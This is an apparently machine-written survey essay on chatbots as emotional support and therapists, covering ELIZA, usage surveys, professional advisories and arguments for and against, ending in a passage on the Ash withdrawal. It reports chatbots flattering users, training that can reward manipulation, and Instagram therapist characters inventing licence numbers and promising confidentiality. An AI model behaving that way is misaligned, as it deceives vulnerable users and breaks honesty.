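# The emotional influence of AI chatbots and their use as therapists

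## How people came to confide in chatbots

People have confided in chatbots, computer programs that converse in text or speech, since the 1960s. This became common only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and other companies followed with rivals such as Gemini and Claude. People use these chatbots for work and homework, but many also talk to them about grief, quarrels, panic and loneliness. Some use them instead of seeing a psychotherapist, or between sessions. Psychologists, psychiatrists, developers and legislators disagree about whether this does people good, a debate that began soon after the first chatbots appeared.

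### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the first chatbot in the mid-1960s and named it ELIZA, after the heroine of Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to pass for a lady. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), he wanted a platform for research on how people converse with machines and how they interpret and misinterpret the replies. He did not intend to build a companion or a therapist.

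Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained the program's simple method so that readers would stop being impressed. The program scanned each typed sentence for keywords and applied a rule attached to the most important one. Given "It seems that you hate me", it found "you" and "me", split the sentence at those words, dropped the opening and put the rest into a stock frame: "What makes you think I hate you". It copied the verb unchanged, so any other verb would have worked as well. When it found no keyword, it printed a content-free remark or reused something the person had typed earlier.

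The rules were kept in a separate file called a script. The best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who follows the client's lead and repeats the client's words as questions. Weizenbaum chose the role for convenience, because a psychiatrist is one of the few conversation partners who can appear to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has a purpose. Weizenbaum pointed out that the speaker supplies this assumption, and that it maintains the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood" whether or not anyone has understood.

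Users took more comfort in ELIZA than its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had expected. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) reproduces his 1967 account of his secretary, who had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine. In that account, she asked to try it, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. In 1976 he wrote that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The evidence for such a broad claim is thin. Nobody has identified the secretary, the archive holds differing versions of the published dialogue, and nobody tested ELIZA in a clinic to see whether its users felt better afterwards. His observation has lasted nonetheless, and the tendency to credit a program with understanding is now called the "ELIZA effect".

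Others saw it as a possible treatment. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who collaborated with Weizenbaum for a time, was developing his own therapy program. In *A computer method of psychotherapy*, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) imagined one computer system handling several hundred patients an hour. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, patients in state psychiatric hospitals might see a therapist once a month if they were lucky, and Colby thought an artificial therapist available at any hour would improve on that, whatever its drawbacks. The astronomer Carl Sagan pictured rows of therapy terminals, like telephone booths, at a few dollars a session.

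Weizenbaum detested the idea of computer psychotherapy. In a passage from his 1976 book quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he granted that computers can make psychiatric judgments and may sometimes make correct ones. He wrote that they still "ought not be given such tasks", because they would reach their answers "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". The pretence of sympathy also troubled him. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, called the book moralistic. He answered that computer psychotherapy "would be moral if it would cure people", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. Evidence of cure could in principle vindicate McCarthy, but it would not answer Weizenbaum's objection, which applies even if the patient recovers.

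### Language models and the three kinds of chatbot

Soon after ChatGPT gained a voice, OpenAI's head of safety posted about an emotional conversation she had with it about stress and work. She wrote that she felt "heard & warm" and that, although she had never tried therapy, she supposed it was probably like this. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* discusses her post alongside the story of ELIZA. Weizenbaum described the same feeling, though the technology that produces it has since changed.

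ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models, programs that write a reply one word or fragment of a word at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, based on the conversation and the reply so far, and selects one. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, which makes it fluent and gives it a great deal of information. People then compare alternative replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer, and the developers adjust the model to make replies of the preferred sort more probable. Raters tend to like answers that are courteous and sympathetic and that fit what they already believe, so this second stage favours warmth and agreement, at times over accuracy. The result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user beyond what the facts support. Under some conditions,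 the same training can also reward manipulation.

Chatbots built this way come in three kinds. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take on all kinds of tasks, and talking about feelings is only one of their many uses. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, are sold as friends, partners or characters. Therapy chatbots, such as Therabot, are built to deliver psychological treatment. Marketing makes the last two kinds harder to tell apart. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, for example, lists both Replika and Woebot, an older wellness chatbot, as products that their companies promote for mental health support.

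The distinction between general-purpose and therapy chatbots matters because people in distress mostly use the general-purpose kind. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 241 patients at a university outpatient clinic in Essen, Germany, who had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, 62 per cent named ChatGPT and 11 per cent Gemini. Very few named a product designed for mental health. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier reviews mostly covered clinical tools with supervision and safeguards, while much of the reported harm involves general-purpose chatbots that people use alone. Findings about either kind, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about the other. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats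 Weekly* (2026), experts at a World Health Organization workshop in January 2026 concluded from this pattern of use that public health measures should cover all generative AI, including systems whose makers never intended them for mental health.

### How many people do it

According to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), the Pew Research Center found that 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33 per cent two years earlier. Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) describes a survey in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. A third of 49 per cent is about 16 per cent, so the two surveys together suggest that roughly one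 American adult in six has sought such help from AI. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, an account of an expert panel held in January 2026, gives a higher figure, with 22 per cent of adults having sought mental health advice from a chatbot.

Figures from other countries are broadly similar. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* cites 28 per cent of an Australian community sample and 37 per cent of adults in the United Kingdom, where people often used chatbots to get through long waits for care.

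NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that many American children turn to chatbots when they are stressed, lonely or anxious, as well as for homework. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a survey weighted to match the national population, found that 19.2 per cent of adolescents and young adults, or about 8.2 million people, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The share was 24 per cent among those aged 18 to 21 and 25 per cent among girls and young women. It was 28 per cent among those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health, which suggests that chatbots do not attract only people without access to care. Nearly two thirds of those who had asked a chatbot for advice had not told anyone about it.

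Psychiatric patients are harder to survey, and the Essen study is one of the first large surveys of them. Over six months, Diel and colleagues questioned new patients at the clinic, all with a diagnosed disorder. Of the 812 who answered, 30.1 per cent had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. The rate was nearly the same among patients who had never had psychotherapy, had finished it or were still in it, so chatbots appear to supplement treatment as often as they replace it. Most users who reported how often they consulted a chatbot did so at least weekly. Of the 197 who answered a question about personal crises, 61 per cent had used a chatbot during one, and two thirds of that group had found it unhelpful. Patients decided for themselves what counted as a crisis. The survey also reached only people who had sought human help, so it missed anyone who had been satisfied with a chatbot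 alone.

Published estimates vary much more than these. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* gathers adult surveys with results between 24 and 47 per cent, and cites a review whose sources ranged from 3 to 70 per cent of AI users. Most of the variation comes from what each researcher counted. Some give a percentage of the whole population, and others a percentage of chatbot users, who are about half of it, or of people with a mental health condition, who confide more. Estimates also depend on wording. The panellist John Torous, a psychiatrist, arrived at one person in three by defining "emotional support" broadly, whereas 22 per cent of adults had sought mental health advice. A figure of 54 per cent comes from a ten-country consumer survey about "emotional or mental well-being purposes", which could include asking for a bedtime routine. People who volunteer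 for online panels may also be keener on new technology than other people.

How often people seek such advice makes the largest difference to the figures. In the American survey of young people, 19.2 per cent had ever asked for it, but only 42.8 per cent of those did so at least monthly and 5.8 per cent daily or almost daily. That is about 8 per cent and 1 per cent of all young people. The share is smaller still when conversations are counted instead of people. Someone who has a hundred conversations in a month, two of them about a failing marriage, counts as one full user in a survey but only 2 per cent of the traffic in a company's records. A third of users could therefore have had an emotional conversation even if only a few per cent of all conversations are emotional. Even so, the 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users who OpenAI estimates show signs of severe distress amount to more than a million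 people.

### Telling whether it helps

In the same survey of young people, 92 per cent of those who had asked chatbots for advice rated it somewhat or very helpful. But *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) found that more of the American public think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help. Neither opinion shows what effect chatbots have on their users. People tend to look for help when they feel at their worst, and many would feel better some weeks later without any.

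In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to conditions by chance. This spreads the severe cases, the optimists and the people about to recover anyway across the groups, so in a large enough trial a later difference between the groups is probably due to the condition. The result also depends on the comparison condition, in which people without the chatbot may wait, keep a journal or talk to a person. For example, people who use a chatbot might improve more than people on a waiting list but no more than people who keep a journal.

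Researchers often need to compare two groups, and an effect size expresses how large the difference is. It is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The ages in the Essen data are an example. Chatbot users averaged 34.89 years and non-users 43.74, a gap of 8.85 years. The standard deviation, pooled across both groups, was about 13.4 years, so the effect size is 8.85 divided by 13.4, or 0.66. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even at 0.66, the groups overlap a good deal, and a randomly picked non-user would be older than a randomly picked user about two times in three. Nobody assigned these patients to use a chatbot, so the effect size doesn't show why the ages differ. A treatment trial would compare average symptom scores instead, and would assign patients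 to the groups at random.

There are three main positions on what to do, and a person can hold more than one. Some clinicians and legislators want to keep chatbots out of the therapist's role. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said on the National Academy of Medicine panel that the field has no consensus that chatbots can replace therapy in any way, and several US states have passed laws restricting the use of AI for mental health. Others repeat Colby's argument that human therapists are too few and too expensive. Millions of people will otherwise get no help, they argue, so an imperfect listener at three in the morning may be worth having. A third group points out that people already confide in general-purpose chatbots, and wants developers to change how the systems behave. Suggestions from Wright's panel included limiting long conversations, barring chatbots from claiming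 to hold a professional licence, and immediately putting users in distress in touch with crisis services.

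## The case against chatbots as therapists

Critics of chatbot therapists mostly accept that talking to a chatbot can be comforting, but they object to treating it as therapy. They argue that psychotherapy requires several things chatbots lack, and some believe better engineering will never supply all of them. That last claim is the hardest to defend because it must also hold for future chatbots.

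### What the professional bodies advise

The fullest official statement is the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (November 2025). It covers general-purpose chatbots and wellness apps, but not products that regulators have approved as treatments. Its first recommendation is against relying on chatbots or apps for psychotherapy, though they may supplement a continuing relationship with a therapist. The association saw no consensus that these products are qualified to provide mental health care, diagnosis or, in most cases, even advice. The qualifications it lists include recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge, understanding the person's history, reading non-verbal cues and assessing danger.

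The association acknowledged early studies linking purpose-built apps to lower self-reported stress, loneliness, depression and anxiety, but pointed out that these studies did not include general-purpose chatbots. It also made the political argument that favouring unregulated chatbots over investment in human care would be "an abdication of our responsibility". This objection partly holds even if chatbots help their users, since a government could treat the chatbots as a reason to train fewer therapists.

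In June 2026 the American Psychological Association repeated, in *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, that AI is "not a safe or effective replacement" for a qualified provider. This time it also published a guide for people who use chatbots anyway, which suggests asking the chatbot to challenge their thinking and checking its information with a clinician. In the accompanying survey of 1,242 licensed psychologists, 93 per cent had concerns about certain patients using chatbots, and 54 per cent were comfortable with some patients doing so. Only about 6 per cent of the psychologists invited completed the survey.

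British practitioners have similar worries. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, in which 88 per cent raised concerns about the lack of clinical oversight and 80 per cent about clients relying too much on the technology. Psychiatrists look more divided. In *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), the American Psychiatric Association's survey of its members, 40 per cent called AI-assisted treatment riskier than traditional strategies and 38 per cent said AI would make professionals more effective. All these surveys record the opinions of people whose livelihoods the technology may affect, and they are better evidence of which harms clinicians fear than of how often those harms occur.

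### What therapy requires

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tried to define good therapy before testing chatbots against it. They identified 17 common features in ten documents that guide clinicians in the United States and Britain, including ethical codes, clinical guidelines and treatment manuals. Nine of the documents stress the alliance between therapist and client. Seven call on the therapist to redirect the client, for example by challenging a mistaken belief, and five provide for hospitalising a client when necessary. The manuals mostly teach variants of cognitive behavioural therapy, which trains people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits, so the list may represent other traditions poorly.

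Moore and colleagues separated practical barriers, which a better model might overcome, from foundational ones, which would remain as long as the therapist was a language model. Critics often conflate the two.

### An alliance with someone who has a stake in it

The therapeutic alliance is usually defined, following the psychologist Edward Bordin, as agreement on goals, agreement on tasks and a bond between therapist and client (Cadena, Walther and Brünahl, *From Alliance to Nexus*, 2026). Many reviews have linked a stronger alliance to better results, whatever the school of therapy.

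Clinicians tend to attribute this link to the presence of a person who cares. One therapist interviewed for *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* said that people are helped most by knowing there is "another person there with you that cares about you". The most prominent theme in comments from 354 mental health professionals in 25 countries was that AI cannot replace this relationship (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, 2026). Moore and colleagues argue that empathy requires experiencing what someone is going through and caring deeply about it, and that a language model cannot take part in a therapeutic alliance because it has no identity and nothing at stake.

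Even if that is right, patients may only need to believe that the empathy is real. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* distinguishes three kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is recognising what another person feels, emotional empathy is sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy is concern for the person and readiness to help. On this account, AI will probably do well at cognitive empathy, but current AI lacks the other two. However, *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* reports that in two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, patients' ratings of empathy predicted success better than therapists' or observers' ratings. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* describes perceived empathy as a medium-sized predictor. If the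 perception of empathy is what helps patients, a chatbot that creates the same impression might get the same results.

These findings don't establish that real empathy is necessary, or that a patient's belief in it is enough. They come from treatment by human therapists, so patients who felt cared for were often right, and the findings can't show what happens when nobody cares. Patients may also judge empathy more accurately than observers do, in which case their ratings predict success because they reflect real empathy more closely. And patients who are already recovering may think more warmly of their therapists.

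According to *A bridge, not a destination*, chatbot users' scores on alliance questionnaires are sometimes comparable to those for face-to-face therapy, but they may reflect qualities that users project onto the system. A chatbot that adopts whatever goal the user proposes will also score well on agreement without having negotiated anything. Cadena and colleagues argue that such agreement means little, and they would measure an alliance only where the chatbot can challenge the user and repair the strain that follows. This is a good objection to the questionnaires, but it depends on how chatbots behave, which can change.

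One argument against chatbot therapists would apply however much the technology improved. Moore and colleagues observe that some people find it easier to confide in a chatbot because no human is listening, but for the same reason, a chatbot cannot give them full practice at being vulnerable with another person. Someone who struggles with trust or fear of rejection may need that practice, while someone who wants to sleep better may not. The argument therefore holds for some patients and some kinds of therapy, but critics who extend it to all therapy are assuming what they need to prove. Blease and colleagues report their respondents' conviction that human presence is irreplaceable, but call it a professional assumption rather than a settled fact.

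Some critics would reject any test of AI therapy based on its results. *The algorithmic patient* warns of a "Turing trap", the temptation to judge AI therapy by whether it can mimic the outputs of human therapy, such as reduced symptoms. Weizenbaum's moral objection was of this kind.

### Challenge as well as comfort

A good therapist sometimes has to disagree with the patient, which can strain the alliance. Therapists call such a strain a rupture. Cadena and colleagues cite research in which patients benefited when the therapist acknowledged a rupture and resolved it with them. In Psychiatric Times' *Human Kindness Is a Key Advantage in Our Competition With Chatbot Therapists* (2026), Frances and Ruffalo, both from academic psychiatry, argue that kindness sometimes means saying no, setting limits or helping a patient face something painful. "Therapy naturally involves gentle friction," says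 Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*.

A sycophantic chatbot, which validates whatever it receives, may comfort a grieving person but harm someone who is starving herself. Cadena and colleagues cite a comparison in which raters found chatbots' replies more empathetic than psychotherapists', but the psychotherapists asked more clarifying questions and did more to explore harmful patterns.

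Prinstein thinks AI is "destined" to fall short here, but few other critics go that far. His colleague Arthur Evans, the association's chief executive, told Scientific American that psychologists are not opposed to building on the technology, though he saw nothing on the market that was good enough. Frances and Ruffalo write "never say never", and Cadena and colleagues think a chatbot that challenges its users is foreseeable. Developers can train a model to disagree, though teaching it when to disagree is harder.

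The critics' better argument is about the business model. The psychologist Marie Bragg told Scientific American that designing a platform to keep people engaged is a different goal from caring for patients. Frances and Ruffalo add that users prefer and demand engaging chatbots, so a company that makes its product more challenging may lose customers. This is a strong reason to distrust a chatbot funded by subscriptions or advertising, but a weaker reason to distrust one that a health service buys and judges by its patients' recovery.

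### Reading what is unsaid and acting on danger

Therapists also notice what patients don't put into words. The American Psychological Association's advisory mentions body language, facial expression and the tone and rhythm of speech, none of which a typed message conveys. Some clinicians in the study by Blease and colleagues argued that therapy works partly through bodily and unconscious processes that AI cannot access.

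The narrower objection applies to chatbots that use only text, but Blease and colleagues point to systems that also process images and sound. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that licensed therapists who work by text improve their patients' outcomes, though by less than therapists who meet them in person. Non-verbal cues therefore seem to be helpful but not essential. Other parts of therapy depend more on physical presence. A therapist treating obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, may visit the patient's home or use a feared object in the session.

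A therapist has to recognise when someone is in danger and then act. Experiments on crisis replies have tested whether chatbots recognise danger, and models may get better at this, but acting on it is a separate problem. In the United States a therapist has a legal duty to warn or protect anyone whom a client credibly threatens, and Moore and colleagues find it unclear what a chatbot should do in that position. A chatbot also has no authority to admit anyone to hospital and cannot sit with someone until help arrives.

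*Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, 2023) describes an imaginary patient, Jane, who loses her job and can no longer afford weekly therapy, so her therapist adds a chatbot that costs ten dollars a month. When Jane later tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, it offers exercises and helpline numbers and alerts the therapist, who phones her. The chatbot alone could not have kept Jane safe, but her therapist could step in. The case suggests that the objection holds for a chatbot working alone, which is how most people use one, but largely fails for a supervised one.

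### Confidentiality and responsibility

Patients tell therapists things they would tell nobody else, partly because the law restricts what a therapist may repeat. According to the scoping review by Diel and colleagues, HIPAA, the main American medical privacy law, does not automatically apply to chatbots, even those marketed for mental health. Moore and colleagues warn that developers may have to train a good therapy chatbot on real therapy conversations, which language models can memorise and repeat. Removing names does not fully solve this, because a model can sometimes identify an author from the writing alone. These failings are serious, but legislators and developers could remedy much of the problem, and OpenAI and Anthropic already offer ways to secure health data.

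Responsibility is harder to build into a chatbot. A licensed therapist must follow a professional code and answer to a state board. Frances and Ruffalo count this accountability among the things that separate a therapist's kindness from a chatbot's imitation of it. A company can pay damages for its chatbot's mistakes, and a law could make it responsible for every reply. But nobody at the company has considered the particular patient and decided what to say. The chatbot will give reasons for a reply if asked, though these may not be what produced it. Evidence about symptoms cannot settle whether patients need a person who is responsible for the judgments made in their care, or whether a company's liability for harm is enough.

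### Therapeutic misconception and false licences

The term "therapeutic misconception" comes from research ethics. A patient who joins a clinical trial may assume that the doctors will choose whatever is best for her, even though the trial's purpose is to gather knowledge. Ethicists have argued that consent based on that assumption is not fully informed. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon apply the term to people who overestimate the therapeutic help a chatbot can give and underestimate its limits.

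They describe four sources of the mistake: marketing, the bond that users form with the chatbot, biased design, and the chatbot's failure to support the user's autonomy. The first two explain most directly why someone would hold a false belief, while the others are closer to defects that a trusting user fails to notice. Their main example of marketing is the website of the wellness chatbot Woebot, which warned that the product should not replace clinical care but also presented it as an answer to waiting lists.

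Some chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* describes a reporter's conversations over several weeks with characters on Meta's AI Studio, some made by other users and some by the reporter. When pressed for credentials, most of the therapist characters gave invented licence numbers and degrees, and some claimed to have private practices. One claimed a doctorate and more than ten years' experience with depressed clients, promised that everything would stay "completely confidential", and offered to help the reporter verify its licence. The American Psychological Association wants legislators to ban such impersonation.

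A ban on false credentials would deal with the clearest cases, but honest labelling may not correct the misconception. Jane's therapist had told her what the chatbot was for, and Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program. *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges* reports that some students thought AI could offer therapy akin to a professional's because it could generate more suitable advice. This shows that the belief exists, but nobody has established how common it is. And while a chatbot's claim to hold a licence is false however good its advice, high hopes of a chatbot are a misconception only if it cannot fulfil them.

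### The alleged harms and the evidence for them

The scoping review by Diel and colleagues, published in August 2026, is the widest survey of critics' concerns. A scoping review maps the research on a subject without grading the quality of each study. This one covers 119 articles, including 32 general essays, editorials and other conceptual pieces. From these 32, Diel and colleagues identified 22 types of harm and sorted them into five groups, with some overlap. The other 87 articles cover particular topics, and most are empirical.

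| Group | Main harms, with the number of conceptual articles naming each | Evidence beyond argument |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric and psychological | Unsuitability for severe cases (9), harmful replies (9), addiction and dependence (9), manipulation (5) | Scripted tests, user reports and correlations |
| Behavioural and relational | Dependence (9), lack of genuine empathy (5), therapeutic misconception (2) | Many correlational studies and interviews on dependence |
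| Cognitive and educational | Overreliance on chatbots for thinking (7) | Correlational studies and three experiments |
| Safety failures in replies | False information (12), bias (12), sycophancy (9) | Scripted tests of replies, with the effect on users unmeasured |
| Governance and privacy | Weak data protection (13), use of disclosures for marketing (2), sudden shutdown (1) | Interviews about privacy worries and about losing a companion chatbot |

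The numbers show how often authors raise a concern, not how often the harm occurs. Sudden shutdown appears in only one conceptual article, but when researchers interviewed 58 users of a companion chatbot that had closed, the users described something like bereavement. Weak data protection is the most common concern, but its effect on mental health remains unclear.

The review reports only arguments, and no empirical studies, for the claims that chatbots entrench people's identity as patients, damage their relationship with a human therapist, exploit their disclosures for marketing or overwhelm them with too many products to choose from. The claim that chatbots feed delusions has little more support, since six of the seven articles on it are conceptual and the seventh is a test with simulated users. Researchers have shown that chatbots flatter users and agree with them, but Diel and colleagues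 found no research on whether this worsens users' symptoms. The best-supported harm, a decline in performance after handing mental work to a chatbot, has little to do with therapy.

Diel and colleagues deliberately left out articles on benefits, and they warn readers not to conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits. Moore and colleagues argue that because therapy can go badly wrong, the burden of proof should fall on developers, and they call for precautionary restrictions in the meantime. Blease and colleagues think many clinicians who reason this way have not compared chatbots with the alternatives. Conventional therapy carries its own risks, and patients who cannot get it would otherwise have no support at all.

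## The case for chatbots as emotional support

The case for chatbots as emotional support requires only that talking to one leaves people better off than they would have been without it, even if a therapist would have helped them more. This is easiest to argue for people who would otherwise get no help, so defenders of chatbots usually start with the shortage of care.

### The shortage of care

More than a billion people, nearly one in seven, have a mental disorder, according to the World Health Organization's *World mental health today* (2025). Only about 9 per cent of people with major depression receive minimally adequate treatment, defined as at least eight psychotherapy visits, or at least a month of medication and four visits to a doctor. The share is 27 per cent in high-income countries and below 5 per cent in 90 countries.

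The median country has 13.5 mental health workers of any kind per 100,000 people. Low-income countries have about one and high-income countries about 67. If one in seven people has a mental disorder, each worker in the median country has more than 1,000 people to look after. The figure is about 210 in high-income countries and 13,000 in low-income ones. The WHO notes that not everyone with a disorder needs treatment, but even if half need none, each worker in the median country still has more than 500 people to look after.

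Defenders of chatbots can accept the American Psychological Association's call for investment in human care and still point out that training clinicians takes years. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* cites a federal projection that the United States will be short of about 43,800 psychiatrists and 99,800 psychologists by 2038. That projection includes only demand from people who already use services.

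The shortage is worst, however, where people are least able to use a chatbot. In 2024, 27 per cent of people in low-income countries were online, compared with 93 per cent in high-income ones. The WHO recommends making better use of digital technology, but warns that relying on it too heavily could exclude some of the people who most need care.

The scarcity of care also doesn't show that chatbots are a safe substitute. Someone with no other help has more to gain from a good reply, but also has nobody to notice a bad one. Diel and colleagues surveyed patients in Essen and found that some had used chatbots in ways that could worsen their disorders. A few patients with eating disorders, including one with bulimia, had asked for help counting calories or losing weight. Another patient, when anxious, would ask whether enlarged lymph nodes could mean cancer. People who compulsively seek reassurance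 may be better off without an answer.

### Cost, hours and shame

Many chatbots are free. In a March 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), 30 per cent of uninsured American adults had used AI for mental health advice in the past year, compared with 14 per cent of the insured. Among people who had used AI for any kind of health advice, 65 per cent wanted a quick answer, and 19 per cent gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. Cost was a major reason for 32 per cent of those with household incomes under $40,000.

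Poverty only partly explains why people use chatbots for emotional support, since many users could probably pay for other help. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a survey of 4,641 people in seven countries, found that high socioeconomic status was the strongest predictor of using AI for this purpose.

Chatbots are also available at night. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026 and found that questions about emotional wellbeing made up a larger share of them in the evening and at night than in the morning. Closed clinics may be one reason, but people's moods also tend to worsen over the day, and they have more time to think in the evening. Whatever the cause, many of these questions come when a therapist is hard to reach. In a poll by Gallup and the health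 organisation West Health, 42 per cent of recent users of AI for health said they had wanted help outside business hours.

Some people could talk to a person but are ashamed to. In the same poll, 18 per cent had been too embarrassed to talk to someone. In the Belgian survey *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 47 per cent of student users and 38 per cent of users from the general public found a chatbot easier to talk to than a real person. Others worry about being a burden. One respondent quoted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) wrote, "I can cry to it instead of bothering my husband."

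A friend who hears a confidence may judge it, repeat it or bring it up in a later quarrel. A chatbot won't repeat it to people the user knows, though the company that runs the chatbot may keep the conversation. Many users seem willing to accept that risk. KFF found that 77 per cent of the public worried about the privacy of medical information given to AI, yet 41 per cent of those who had used AI for health had uploaded some of their own.

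People can also find comfort in a chatbot without mistaking it for a person. In interviews for Data & Society's *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?*, some users called the chatbot "just a tool" and still found the conversations meaningful. Such users don't appear to have the therapeutic misconception, though it is a real risk.

The main objection is that people may end up hiding from others what they tell the machine. In a Leiden University article (2026), the researcher Ziemer warns that people who mostly work through their emotions with a chatbot may never learn to have difficult conversations. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day study in which daily personal conversations with ChatGPT reduced people's stated preference for confiding in humans.

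Of the Belgians from the general public who were in therapy at the time of the survey, 64 per cent had not told their therapist about their conversations with chatbots. But the survey didn't ask whether they had told the therapist about the problems they had discussed. A patient who tells her therapist that she drinks, but not that she told ChatGPT first, has hidden very little, whereas the therapist can't help with her drinking if she tells only ChatGPT.

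### The effect depends on the alternative

In his 2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin argues that neither the critics' usual comparison of chatbots with a good therapist nor the defenders' comparison with nothing is right for everyone. The effect of using a chatbot is the difference between what happens to the user and what would have happened otherwise (the counterfactual). The result of a trial therefore also depends on what the chatbot is compared with.

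Ruth, an imaginary user, has quarrelled with her sister and is still awake at one in the morning. She talks it over with a general-purpose chatbot, and the next evening she rates her distress at 5 out of 10. The table gives made-up distress ratings for what she might have done instead.

| What Ruth would otherwise have done | Her distress the next evening | Effect of using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
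| Brooded alone | 7 | 2 points better |
| Written to a stranger online | 5 | No difference |
| Phoned a sympathetic friend | 4 | 1 point worse |
| Talked to a therapist | 3 | 2 points worse |

The chatbot's reply is the same in all four rows, but its effect ranges from clearly good to clearly bad depending on what it replaced. With no one to talk to, Ruth would have gone over the quarrel until morning. A stranger might have been as attentive as the chatbot and known as little about her. Her friend knows the sister and would have called again the next day, and a therapist might have noticed that Ruth has the same quarrel with everyone.

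The average effect therefore depends on how many users would have chosen each alternative. Suppose that of 100 people like Ruth, 60 would have brooded, 10 written to a stranger, 25 phoned a friend and 5 seen a therapist. The chatbot then reduces average distress by 0.85 points. If only 20 would have brooded and 60 would have phoned a friend, with 10 in each of the other groups, it increases average distress by 0.4 points.

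The ratings could easily be different. A loyal friend might have told Ruth that her sister was entirely to blame and left her angrier than before. Tappin suggests that people's confidants may be more sycophantic than chatbots, though none of the research he discusses measured this. The quality of therapy also varies. An opinion piece in Pirate Wires (2025) accuses opponents of AI therapists of assuming that contemporary therapy is good. That accusation is too sweeping, but it is fair to compare chatbots with the therapy a person would actually get. In the West Health poll, 21 per cent of recent users of AI for health said one reason they used it was that they had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider.

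The right comparison also depends on who is deciding. No therapist is available to Ruth at one in the morning, so the comparison with a therapist is irrelevant to her choice that night. It matters a great deal to a health service that could spend the same money on chatbots or on therapists. A developer could also release a better chatbot, so showing that the current one is better than brooding does not excuse a fault the developer could have fixed.

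Tappin's argument is sound, and researchers already accept the principle behind it. His examples include experiments on loneliness and the Therabot trial, which compared the chatbot with a waiting list. But the argument alone cannot show that chatbots do good. Ruth's rating the next evening doesn't show whether she and her sister are speaking a year later, and an average improvement can hide serious harm to a few people. The alternatives may also change as more people use chatbots. Tappin points out that the friend someone would have called may be busy with a chatbot too. In that case, chatbots would look better partly because they had made friends harder to reach.

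### What chatbots replace in practice

There is still little evidence about what support people would have without chatbots. For *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, Verasight asked 353 adults in September 2025 whether they would have someone to talk to about their mental health if they could no longer use a chatbot. Fifty-three per cent said they had a strong network of friends and family, 22 per cent said they routinely saw a professional, and 17 per cent had nobody. The other 8 per cent said they didn't use chatbots for this purpose. Among those who did, about one in five had nobody else.

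The access argument in its strictest form therefore applies to a large minority of these users. It applies to more of their conversations if people with good friends still hesitate to ring them late at night, as Ruth might.

The withdrawal of a chatbot in Britain gave researchers a more direct way to find out what people do without one. Slingshot AI withdrew Ash, its wellbeing chatbot, from the UK in January 2026 because it was unclear how regulators would treat such a product. Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, then asked former users where they had turned for support. These were the main sources they named:

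| Main source of support after Ash | Share of former users |
|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 27% |
| No support sought | 26% |
| Friends, family or partner | 16% |
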